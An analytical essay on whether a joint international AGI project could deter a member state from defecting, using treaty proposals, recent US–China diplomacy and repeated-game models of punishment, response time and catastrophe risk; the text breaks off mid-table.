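# The credibility of punishing a member that defects from a joint AGI project

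## What a joint AGI project is and how a member could defect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people can do. In a joint AGI project, several states develop AGI together, or hold it back together, under shared rules. No such project exists, but researchers have drafted several. As in alliances, cartels and arms-control treaties, a member may gain more by breaking the rules than by keeping them, and every draft has to deal with this problem. A member defects when it breaks the agreement by pursuing advanced AI for itself, openly or secretly.

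To prevent defection, the other members have to threaten a punishment, usually expulsion, sanctions or a cutoff of computer chips. All of these take time to hurt, and a defector that meanwhile builds far more powerful AI than anyone else's may no longer care. A threat is credible only if the members would still want to carry it out when the time came, and it deters only if it would still hurt the defector then. There are reasons to doubt that threats against a member defecting from an AGI project would meet either condition.

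### Proposals

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives an unusually concrete design for a joint project, though the research group presents it as work in progress. The design is based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that more likely.

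Members would vote in proportion to their equity. The US would get 52%, the other eight founders would share 15%, countries "in good standing" would share 10%, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy equity too, but without votes. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approves and can check that the model is not learning to automate AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

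Half of the project's computing power would be in the US and half in the other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use the model unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought says these measures guard against defection by the US, which might otherwise take over the data centres once AGI exists. The partners would depend heavily on them because the US could block any vote to punish it. Under the draft treaty, enforcement is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes, and the US would hold 52%.

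*AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, describes a different arrangement. In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. The two rivals have their own AI industries and agree to restrain them, rather than sharing one laboratory.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an even looser arrangement in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" to enforce common standards, such as watermarks or distinct hardware, so that others can tell military AI from civilian AI. Such a cartel pools very little, so a defector has less to steal and also less to lose by leaving.

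### What states have agreed so far

As of the end of November 2026, no agreement in force comes close to any of these drafts. The two leading AI powers have only a dialogue, which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to in September (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

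After the meeting, Bessent announced another understanding, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

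In the same week as the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it may still buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Under any later treaty, Washington would therefore be threatening China with a cutoff that is already partly in force and that China is already preparing to live with.

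The wider agreements commit their members to less. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China presents as a body for cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The US and 16 other countries have endorsed an initiative to speed up science with AI, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). In the White House accord of September, six American companies made voluntary promises with no formal means of enforcement, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Britain hopes that the G20 countries will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Trump, however, has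 said that the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The closest thing to a penalty here is a suggestion from Emmanuel Macron, which nobody has adopted. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that, in a message to a UN summit in Barbados, he argued that companies and countries should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, a declaration whose signatories include 18 heads of state and government, before they get access to markets.

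### Ways to defect

A member can withdraw. It gives notice, stops admitting inspectors and trains whatever models it likes in its own territory. Its partners know from the first day that it has left, and it starts with the chips and researchers it already has, plus whatever it learned from the project.

A hidden parallel programme is slower to build and much harder for the other members to respond to. The member goes on voting and paying its share while a second team works somewhere else. It has to conceal chips, electricity and staff, which probably keeps the programme small, but research from the joint project may have made a small programme sufficient. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised this problem after another reader suggested placing Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. The commenter argued that if somebody then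 discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know of it, and either could use it without telling the other. The worry applies to any project whose members share research, because the access that lets them check on each other also helps each of them learn how to continue alone.

A member could defect by copying the project's model weights, which would let it start at the frontier instead of spending years catching up. Splitting the encrypted weights among the founders would make this difficult, but researchers would still know the project's methods when they returned home.

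A member that hosts the project's machines could also defect by expelling its partners. It would not need to hide or copy anything, because the machines are already on its territory and it could use soldiers to keep the partners out. Forethought worries about this case most. Under its plan, the partners would still hold the other half of the computing power, so they would not start from nothing. A state might well combine these routes, running a covert programme first and breaking openly with the project once it was ready.

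### Ways to punish

Forethought lists threats that America's partners could use to get it to join an international project. The same measures would serve against a member that leaves, and together with the penalties in the draft treaty they cover most of what anyone has suggested:

- Exclusion. The defector loses its votes, its share of the profits, its access to the project's models and, under Forethought's draft, the right to buy the most advanced chips.
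- Sanctions. The others shut it out of trade in AI and in products made with AI, or forbid their citizens to work on its projects.
- A chip cutoff. They stop selling it processors and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use to print the finest circuits.
- Resumed racing. They give up their own restraint and build a rival programme (Forethought speaks of an "Airbus for AGI"), or supply the defector's main competitor.
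- Sabotage. They attack its data centres with malware or missiles, and in the extreme case go to war.

Forethought says its threats "might not even need to be particularly credible", since the US would give up rather little by joining a project it mostly controls. That may be right about joining, but it doesn't apply to a member that has been inside for some years and now thinks AGI is months away, because that member has far more to gain by leaving than the US has to gain by staying out today.

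### Whether anyone could get beyond punishment

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that other states can no longer resist or punish its holder. Whether AI could confer one is disputed, including within the volume by Kreps and colleagues.

James Fearon argues that the great powers would still be able to destroy one another with nuclear weapons after AGI. A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival in a single strike would have to get a very complex operation right the first time, because it could not rehearse under real conditions. The rival could set out decoys, randomise its procedures, disconnect its systems from the network or find other ways to deliver its weapons. So even a state with a huge AI-driven lead in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade another nuclear-armed great power.

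*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), an unsigned blog essay, takes the opposite view. It claims that nuclear deterrence works because a country can survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas a country that comes second to superintelligence would have no comparable response. The essay gives little argument for this claim, and Fearon has the better case on the narrow question of invasion.

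But punishing a defector takes more than being able to survive it. Of Forethought's nine founding countries, only the US and Britain have their own nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they are poorly suited to making another state return stolen weights or shut down a training run. If the defector also has them, they protect it from the harsher kinds of sabotage. A defector could therefore escape every practical punishment even if it couldn't conquer anybody, and that would be enough to make a joint project unstable.

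Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that leaders act on what they think the technology can do, and Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel it has to strike first. Likewise, if a member's leaders are convinced that AGI would protect them from punishment, the threat of sanctions won't stop them from defecting, even if they are wrong.

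### The repeated game, and where it breaks

Game theorists have a standard account of how a threat can keep a bargain together. It begins with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other one does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. These are the payoffs that *Why AGI is not like climate change* gives to two rivals in an AGI race, with A's first, 4 for the best outcome and 1 for the worst:

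| | B keeps the rules | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rules** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If they play only once, both defect. By defecting, A gets 4 instead of 3 when B keeps the rules, and 2 instead of 1 when B doesn't.

If they play repeatedly, each can adopt a trigger strategy, which is to cooperate until someone is seen to defect and then punish. In the simplest version, the punishment is to defect in every later round. Whether this deters A depends on how much A cares about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures this by giving the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's. It can also include the ordinary risk that there will be no next round. The essay only ranks the outcomes, so adding the numbers up over time means treating them as amounts. Keeping the rules is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defecting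 is worth 4 now and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the rules is worth at least as much as defecting whenever δ is ½ or more. A patient player with a δ of 0.9 would get 30 from keeping the rules and 22 from defecting, so it keeps them. If δ is 0.2, the totals are 3.75 and 4.5, so an impatient player defects.

The threat is also credible in this game. Once A has permanently defected, B gets 2 if it also defects and only 1 if it keeps following the rules, so B does better by carrying out its threat.

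Only part of this applies to a joint project with several members. A patient member still has to weigh a gain today against later losses. But sanctions and sabotage also hurt the states that impose them, so each partner would rather another partner imposed them. The table also omits the possibility that a partner sides with the defector.

A deeper problem, which arises even with two players, is that there may be no chance to retaliate against a defector. The essay compares AGI with overfishing, where cheating gradually empties the sea, so the prize for cheating shrinks and the other fleets have many seasons in which to retaliate. On the most pessimistic view, an AGI race is close to a single round, and whoever reaches AGI first locks in the result.

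Suppose that A's defection succeeds before B can respond, and that A then collects 4 in every round instead of falling back to 2. Defecting is now worth 4/(1 − δ), against 3/(1 − δ) for keeping the rules. For the patient player with δ = 0.9, who kept the rules in the ordinary game, that is 40 against 30. Defecting is worth more at every value of δ, and the gain grows with δ, so the patience that sustained cooperation before now strengthens the incentive to defect. A trigger strategy works only if the game continues after the defection, and a successful defector may be able to end it.

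## Working out when a threat of punishment deters

The condition for a trigger strategy to work has a simple general form. Let T be what a member gets in a round when it defects and the others still keep the rules (the temptation), R what each gets while everyone keeps them, and P what each gets once the punishment has begun. If the punishment lasts for ever, keeping the rules pays whenever

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

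The numerator is the defector's gain in the round in which it cheats, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls when the punishment starts. The payoffs in *Why AGI is not like climate change* (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2) give the same minimum of ½ as before. If T were 10, δ would have to be at least 7/8. But as long as P is lower than R, some δ below 1 is high enough, because the defector gains only once but loses in every later round.

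This is a simple case of the folk theorem. In 1986 Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved a version for players who discount the future and make only credible threats. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) gives a version in which sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible set of payoffs above a certain threshold, including ones that self-interested players could never reach in a single round. The survey *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) adds that for patient enough players, even a small loss in every future round outweighs any finite gain in one.

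Scholars of international relations took up the idea in the 1980s to explain how states can cooperate with no government above them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could shoot down the other's in return. He agrees that a long "shadow of the future", meaning that states care a lot about later dealings, makes an agreement easier to enforce. But he argues that it also makes states bargain harder over the terms, since they will have to live with those terms for longer. Concern for later dealings would therefore help hold a joint AGI project together, but it could also delay the project's founding.

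The theorem also applies only if the game has no known last round. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, both players defect in the last one because nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. A treaty with an end date, such as the ten-year delay in the AI Futures Project's scenario, could collapse in this way if its members expected to have nothing worth protecting afterwards.

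### When the prize lasts as long as the punishment

Punishment that takes many rounds to begin can still deter a patient player. With the same payoffs, suppose a defector gets 4 in each of the first N rounds and 2 in every round after that. Keeping the rules is then worth at least as much as defecting whenever δ^N is ½ or more. A player with a δ of 0.9 therefore keeps the rules if N is at most 6, and a player with a δ of 0.99 keeps them if N is at most 68.

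If the punishment never begins, however, N is infinite, δ^N is zero for any δ below 1, and no amount of patience is enough. The folk theorem shows that patient players can cooperate, but it assumes they can still punish a defector, which they cannot do once the defector has a decisive advantage.

Economists who study war noticed the problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modeled conflict over time and showed that agents who value the future more may waste more resources on fighting. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) considered two rivals who can either divide a prize in every period or fight once for all of it, after which the loser can never challenge the winner again. Fighting is destructive, but the winner keeps the whole prize afterwards, so fighting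 becomes more attractive the longer the winner expects to enjoy it.

They tested the prediction on 72 participants in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two participants could split 100 points equally, leaving each with 20 after a fee of 30, or either could force a coin flip. The winner of the flip got 40 points and the loser lost 30. If the game went on, the winner took the full 100 in every later round and the loser got nothing. On average, splitting was the better choice when the chance of another round was below one third. As that chance rose from zero to ¾, the average total for each participant rose from 20 points to 80 with a split and from 5 to 155 with a flip.

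Participants chose the flip more often when the game was likely to continue, and 39 of the 72 chose it at both of the higher probabilities. This is decent evidence that people gamble more when a win lasts longer. It is weaker evidence about threats, because neither player could punish the other: each pair chose only once, and a split bound both players for the rest of the game.

*The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) models a situation closer to that of a joint project. Two states arm, and then either settle a dispute or fight over it. Occasionally, the winner of a fight has a chance to eliminate the loser at a fixed cost. If such chances never arise and fighting destroys nothing, a δ of two thirds is enough to sustain peace without any arms. When elimination is possible and permanent, lasting cooperation becomes impossible as δ approaches 1. The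 two states cooperate until the chance comes, and then they fight. A high cost of elimination helps preserve peace, but sufficiently patient states will accept any fixed cost for a permanent prize.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues also assume that diplomacy always finds the best available equilibrium, so misunderstanding plays no part in the breakdown. If a joint AGI project worked like this, it could run smoothly for years and then fail when a member first came within reach of a decisive advantage. Members' past good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would act at that point.

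Two things make the comparison less discouraging. In a project with several members, a defector has to escape punishment by all the others together, which is harder than beating a single rival. The result also depends on the elimination being permanent. When Caro-Burnett and colleagues let the loser recover, permanent cooperation between very patient states becomes possible again. Deterrence therefore depends a good deal on whether the other members could eventually catch up with a defector.

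### The longest response time that deters

In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether the win or the punishment would come first. The *breakout time* is how long a defector would take to gain a decisive advantage if nobody interfered. The *response time* is how long the others take to stop the defector, also measured from the start of the defection. It includes the *detection lag* before they know of the defection, the time they take to decide, and the time the punishment takes to work. A simple calculation with invented numbers, not taken from published work, illustrates how short the response time has to be.

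Suppose that staying in the project is worth C to a member, a decisive win is worth W, and a bid that the others stop is worth F. W is greater than C, and C is greater than F. Once the member defects, a win arrives at a constant rate λ, so that the breakout time averages 1/λ. If the response time is τ, the chance that the defector has won before the others stop it is

p = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Defecting is then worth pW + (1 − p)F on average, and the threat deters the member if this is no more than C. That requires p to be no greater than (C − F)/(W − F). Putting in the expression for p and solving for τ gives the longest response time that still deters:

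τ ≤ (1/λ) ln[(W − F)/(W − C)]

Suppose membership is worth 1 (C = 1) and F is 0.2, so a failed defector loses four fifths of that value. Suppose also that a win is worth 5 and the breakout time averages 24 months. The member will defect if its chance of winning is more than one in six, which it reaches after 4.4 months. If a win is worth only 2, the member needs a chance of 44 per cent, and the others have 14.1 months to respond. The table gives the longest response time for these and other cases.

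| Value of a win (W) | Failure worth 0.2 | Failure worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 months | 26.4 months |
| 5 | 4.4 months | 9.7 months |
| 20 | 1.0 month | 2.4 months |

The response times that deter are only a few months, even though the average breakout takes two years, because a constant rate means a lucky defector can win in the first weeks. If a breakout always took exactly 24 months, any response within 24 months would stop it, and deterrence would depend only on whether the others could respond in that time. Real breakouts probably fall somewhere between these two cases. For example, if a breakout had two consecutive stages averaging 12 months each, the mean would still be 24 months but an early win would be much less likely. With W = 5 and F = 0.2, the longest response time that still deters would rise from 4.4 to 8.8 months.

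The formula also leaves out discounting, which matters little over such short periods. If the defector received nothing until its bid succeeded or failed, a discount rate of 5 per cent a year would change the 4.4-month figure by about two days.

Much more depends on the assumption that the punishment stops the bid completely. If sanctions only halved λ, then with unlimited time and no discounting the defector would eventually win however quickly the sanctions came, so no response time would be short enough. Slowing the defector would still be useful if the others used the time to catch up or to prepare something stronger, but then this later step would have to deter. The formula also assumes that a bid ends only in a win or in punishment, whereas a defector might fail on its own or build something it cannot control.

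All the quantities are the defector's estimates. A government that expects a win to take six months on average will weigh the threat against that estimate, even if the real figure is three years. At W = 5 and F = 0.2, the other members would then have about five weeks to stop it.

In a project with several members, each has its own C, W, F and λ, and the response has to be fast enough for the one that is hardest to deter. This will often be the member with the most chips and researchers. If one member would need an average of 12 months to build AGI alone and another would need 60, then with the same payoffs the response can take at most 2.2 months for the first and 10.9 for the second. A common procedure that takes six months would deter the second member but not the first.

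### What harsher punishment can buy

A more severe punishment can compensate for a slower response, but with diminishing returns. With W = 5, lowering F from 0.2 to −1 more than doubles the longest response time that still deters, from 4.4 months to 9.7. Deterring with a response time of 24 months would require an F of about −5.9, and 48 months would require about −24.6. Each additional 24 months multiplies the required difference between W and F by about 2.7.

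The formula contains a logarithm because a punishment counts only if the defector has not yet won. The chance that it has not won shrinks exponentially over time, so the punishment has to grow exponentially to matter as much to the defector. It is also hard to see what an F of −24.6 would mean for a nuclear-armed state, since exclusion can only take away what the member got from the project, and even a complete loss of trade would do only limited harm.

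Delaying the breakout works better than making the punishment harsher. The longest response time that still deters is proportional to the average breakout time, 1/λ, so doubling that average from 24 to 48 months gives the others twice as long to respond, at any level of punishment. Splitting model weights among the founders or keeping the data centres in different countries can therefore strengthen a threat without making it harsher. If progress in AI halves the time a defector needs, the others must respond twice as fast. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that monitor each other's restraint and similarly shows that inspections must produce more findings per month when less time is available.

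The members can also make staying more valuable. Raising C from 1 to 2, with W = 5 and F = 0.2, lengthens the allowed response time from 4.4 to 11.3 months. Making failure worse by the same amount, from 0.2 to −0.8, lengthens it only to 8.9 months. The reward has a larger effect because it narrows the gap between winning and keeping the rules as well as widening the gap between keeping the rules and failing. Another practical advantage is that the others provide the reward while the member is still cooperating. However, they must provide it every year, whereas a threat that works never has to be carried out.

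### Racing as the punishment

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a threat to resume racing. They model two profit-maximising firms, but think the results might also apply to competition between the US and China. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own AI's capability and fall with its rival's.

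Fudenberg and Koh compare pacing, in which both firms advance exactly as fast as safety does, with racing, in which both go at full speed forever. Under a grim trigger, the firms pace until one departs from the plan, then race forever. If each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, this threat sustains pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. This result holds when the risk of disaster stays below a certain ceiling. The threat is then also credible, because a firm whose rival is racing does best to race as well.

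They then suppose that a new model stays hidden until its maker deploys it, a fixed time after development. A firm can race unseen during that lag and keep the lead it builds even after its rival responds. Whether pacing can last depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety. If the risk is low, pacing cannot last however short the lag, because a firm does better by racing even if its rival races too. At intermediate risk, pacing can last only if the lag is below some maximum. If the risk is high, pacing can last however long the lag, because neither firm wants to run ahead of safety even when its rival would not notice. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in all three cases, so even where a short lag makes pacing possible, it does not guarantee it.

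These cases correspond closely to the formula for the response time. If the risk doesn't depend on how far the leader gets ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's maximum lag can be rewritten in the same logarithmic form, with a different rate in front. C becomes the value of pacing, W the value of racing against a rival that never notices, and F the value of mutual racing. At low risk, F is greater than C, so the "punishment" is better than keeping the rules. At high risk, W is no greater than C, so racing brings no gain and needs no deterrent. The speed of the response matters only between these levels, where the maximum lag can be very sensitive to the risk. With the profit and discount parameters from one of their illustrations, raising a constant risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the lag about seven times longer.

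Still, neither firm in this model can win outright. However long the lag, the rival can always race afterwards, and the defector's lead stays at the size it reached during the lag, whereas members of a joint AGI project have to worry about a defector they can no longer affect. The model also has no counterpart to expulsion, a chip cutoff or a third member that has to choose sides. The role of common danger does carry over to a joint project. If members believe that a reckless programme could ruin everyone, including its owner, a milder punishment and a slower response can be enough to deter them.

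In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can stop development permanently, each of which would like to stop if the other did. If each learns only after a long delay that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would give up its position for nothing, because the other could not follow in time. With a shorter delay, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to go second.

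Faster monitoring does not always help. If the firms are unsure whether their rival would ever stop, a moderate improvement can reduce what a firm loses by waiting for proof, and so remove an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Even faster monitoring restores that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh show that when observation is instant, no firm goes beyond a certain level of technology, and they say this argument extends to more than two firms. They do not claim the same for their results with delayed observation, which a project with several members would need.

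### A more hopeful model

In *Who's Driving?* (2025), Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, reaches a far more optimistic conclusion. The model has any number of states and laboratories, so it looks closer to a joint project than a contest between two firms does. In each period they choose whether to cooperate and whether to share what they know. Young argues that there is an equilibrium in which everyone does both for ever if the gains from shared knowledge are large enough, verification is affordable and punishment is severe enough. The proof uses the grim-trigger condition from the start of this section, with "cooperate", "defect" and "punishment" in place of R, T and P.

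The optimism comes mainly from the model's limits on what defection can achieve. A defector gains capability in increments and collects its payoff period by period. No level of capability ends the game, so a defector can get ahead but never win. These assumptions ensure that the folk theorem applies and rule out the problem of a lasting prize.

Young also assumes large gains from cooperation. Members put their discoveries and model weights into a common pool, which becomes more useful to each of them as others join. One of the theorem's conditions requires the gain from cooperating to exceed the size of the punishment, and another requires the size of the punishment to exceed the gain from defecting. Together they imply that a member gains more by cooperating than by defecting even in a single period, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A project with such a valuable pool would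 hardly need to threaten anybody, but somebody would have to establish that C is that large, and a member close to AGI may no longer need the pool.

Monitoring is another weak point. Young assumes that an audit catches a defector 80 per cent of the time, but the proof uses a version of the folk theorem in which everyone observes everything. This mismatch probably matters less here than it would elsewhere, because the conditions already strongly favour cooperation.

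The proposal that goes with the model would impose automatic sanctions within 72 hours of a verified breach, starting with the loss of access to the shared weights. If the entire response took three days, from the start of the defection to the end of the bid, then under the invented numbers above (C = 1, F = 0.2 and an average breakout time of 24 months) the threat would deter a member even from a prize worth nearly 200 times as much as staying.

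But the 72 hours start only once a breach is verified, and losing access to the pool does not stop a defector that has already copied what it needs. Young concedes that a laboratory could train a compact model below the detection threshold and then scale it up rapidly. Most of the breakout time might pass before anyone verified that breach.

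## Allowing for the chance that the bid fails

The calculation so far counts every bid that the others do not stop in time as a decisive win. An unstopped bid could also give the defector a useful lead that still leaves it exposed to punishment, or fail because its AI does not work well enough. It could even end in a catastrophe for every state, for example if the defector lost control of its AI.

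Punishment can hurt a defector only if its bid fails, so how much a threat deters depends on the defector's estimate of its chances. A government that puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent expects to be punished one time in ten, so a penalty of 1 unit lowers the expected value of its bid by only 0.1. If it puts its chance at 30 per cent, the same penalty lowers that value by 0.7.

### One attempt or several

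Suppose that a bid the others do not stop in time wins outright with probability s, and otherwise fails and leaves the defector to its punishment. On average it is then worth sW + (1 − s)F instead of W. Putting this into the formula for the longest response time that deters gives

τ ≤ (1/λ) ln[s(W − F) / (s(W − F) − (C − F))]

With the same invented numbers as before (C = 1, F = 0.2, W = 5 and an average breakout time of 24 months), the others can take up to 9.7 months to respond and still deter a bid that has an even chance of winning (s = 0.5), instead of 4.4 months. If s is one sixth or less, defection is not worthwhile however long they take. Punishment is still necessary then, but it can come after the bid has failed. If the others forgave a failed defector and F rose to 1, even a very small chance of winning would make defection worthwhile.

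This result assumes that the defector gets only one attempt. If a failure goes unnoticed and does the defector no harm, the defector can try again, and a low s only delays the win. The longest response time is then the original 4.4 months divided by s.

| Chance that a completed bid wins (s) | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| ¾ | 6.0 months | 5.8 months |
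| ½ | 9.7 months | 8.8 months |
| ¼ | 26.4 months | 17.5 months |
| 1/6 | no limit | 26.3 months |

Training a large model is probably closer to a series of attempts than to a single one, since a laboratory usually starts another run when one gives poor results. A defector that tried to seize the project's data centres would be less likely to get a second attempt, because the partners would notice even if the first failed.

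How low s has to be before defection stops being worthwhile also depends on the prize. If a win is worth 20 instead of 5, s has to be about 4 per cent or less. A leader who believes that the winner will dominate the world permanently may therefore accept very poor odds.

### A lead that pays without being decisive

A bid will probably produce a useful lead more often than a decisive win. One reason is Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also reports the view that espionage would soon erase any advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues more generally that the gains from racing may be smaller than its advocates suppose.

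Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it neutralised nuclear deterrents and brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match or disrupt gradual progress.

But a lead can make defection worthwhile without being decisive. Suppose a completed bid has a 10 per cent chance of a decisive win, a 60 per cent chance of a useful lead and a 30 per cent chance of failure. If the lead is worth 1.5 to the defector even after punishment, the bid is worth 1.46 on average. That is more than membership is worth, so the others have to stop the bid within about 24 months. If the lead were worth no more than a failure, they would have no deadline.

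If punishment cut the value of the lead to 0.7, the bid would be worth 0.98, and the member would stay in the project even if nobody could stop the bid in time. Slow measures such as trade sanctions can therefore deter a member that expects only a lead, though they would come too late against a decisive winner. They deter only if the other members are not too afraid of reprisal to impose them.

### Whether the risk of catastrophe deters

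Suppose a completed bid wins 85 per cent of the time and otherwise ends in a catastrophe worth −10 to the defector. The bid is then worth 2.75 on average, and the longest response time that still deters defection rises from 4.4 to 9.0 months.

That holds only if staying in the project avoids the risk. If the member thinks somebody else would build the same dangerous AI anyway, it faces a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe whatever it does. The value of membership falls to −0.65 and the value of a failed bid to −1.33, and the longest response time goes back to 4.4 months. The severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect that time, because it cancels out of the comparison. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the AGI race has this structure, so even an enormous shared disaster need not restrain it. A joint project that works would avoid this problem, because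 a member that stays has less to fear from the others' AI.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, work out when the danger is great enough to change a state's choice. In their model, two countries each choose between normal development and a faster kind that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than ½. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm, H. Accelerating while the other country does not raises a country's chance of coming first from ½ to 1 − x, so it pays if

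(½ − x)(A − B) > H

For example, if coming first is worth 4 more than coming second and x is ¼, a country gains 1 by accelerating alone. If H is less than 1, accelerating alone is worthwhile and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

If H is more than 1, neither country wants to accelerate alone. But once one does, the other suffers the harm anyway, and by accelerating too it can raise its own chance from x to ½ without suffering further harm. Restraint and racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

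Abraham and colleagues also consider a repeated game, in which AGI arrives in each round with probability q and both countries accelerate permanently once either has done so. Until AGI arrives, they earn returns from ordinary AI. Let M be how much more each earns per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. If a country that accelerates alone earns no more from ordinary AI than it would if both did, the threat works when

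H + M(1 − q)/q > q(½ − x)(A − B)

With H = 0.4, M = 0.1 and the same gain of 1 from accelerating alone, the threat works only while the chance of AGI in the next round is below one half. The closer AGI is, the fewer rounds of punishment a defector expects and the less time its rival has to catch up. This threat too could therefore work for years and then stop working when AGI is near.

In the model, AGI is certain to arrive and there are no sanctions or sabotage, so the worst that can happen to a country that bids, apart from the shared harm, is that it comes second. The model also has only two countries. In a joint project, a lone defector would compete with the pooled resources of the other members, which would probably make x larger and defection less attractive.

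Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a race to superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept racing advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They point out that, under these assumptions, a bid is very dangerous for the state that makes it. Rivals would have reason to attack its data centres before it succeeded. AI that improved fast enough to overwhelm every military would also be especially hard to control. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to take over their own country.

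Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Their table fits the argument only if each pair lists the second player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state can expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They infer that verification of a treaty to hold back can be far from perfect and that the treaty would hardly need enforcement.

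The conclusion depends on valuing a solitary win at only a fifth of mutual restraint, so that W is less than C. The danger of war and loss of control may justify this low value, but it is less clear that the danger of a takeover at home does. A takeover would be a loss to the country, but the leaders who would hold power afterward may well see it as a gain, and they decide whether to defect.

The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how the answer depends on who is ahead. In its model, two states each choose once between pausing and racing. A state can win safely, which is worth 1, lose safely, or suffer a catastrophe along with its rival. The risk of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 per cent if it raced. Racing makes a state more likely to win.

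The figures in the table come from their formulas, assuming that losing is worth nothing and that uncertainty about the technology is low (0.1 on their scale). The last column shows how bad a catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a state to pause when its rival does.

| State | Chance of winning if both pause | Chance if it races alone | Cost of catastrophe needed for a pause |
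|---|---|---|---|
| Either state, if level | 50% | 82% | 1.6 |
| Leader by 0.1 | 73% | 92% | 0.4 |
| Laggard by 0.1 | 27% | 62% | 2.8 |
| Leader by 0.2 | 88% | 97% | none |
| Laggard by 0.2 | 12% | 38% | 3.6 |

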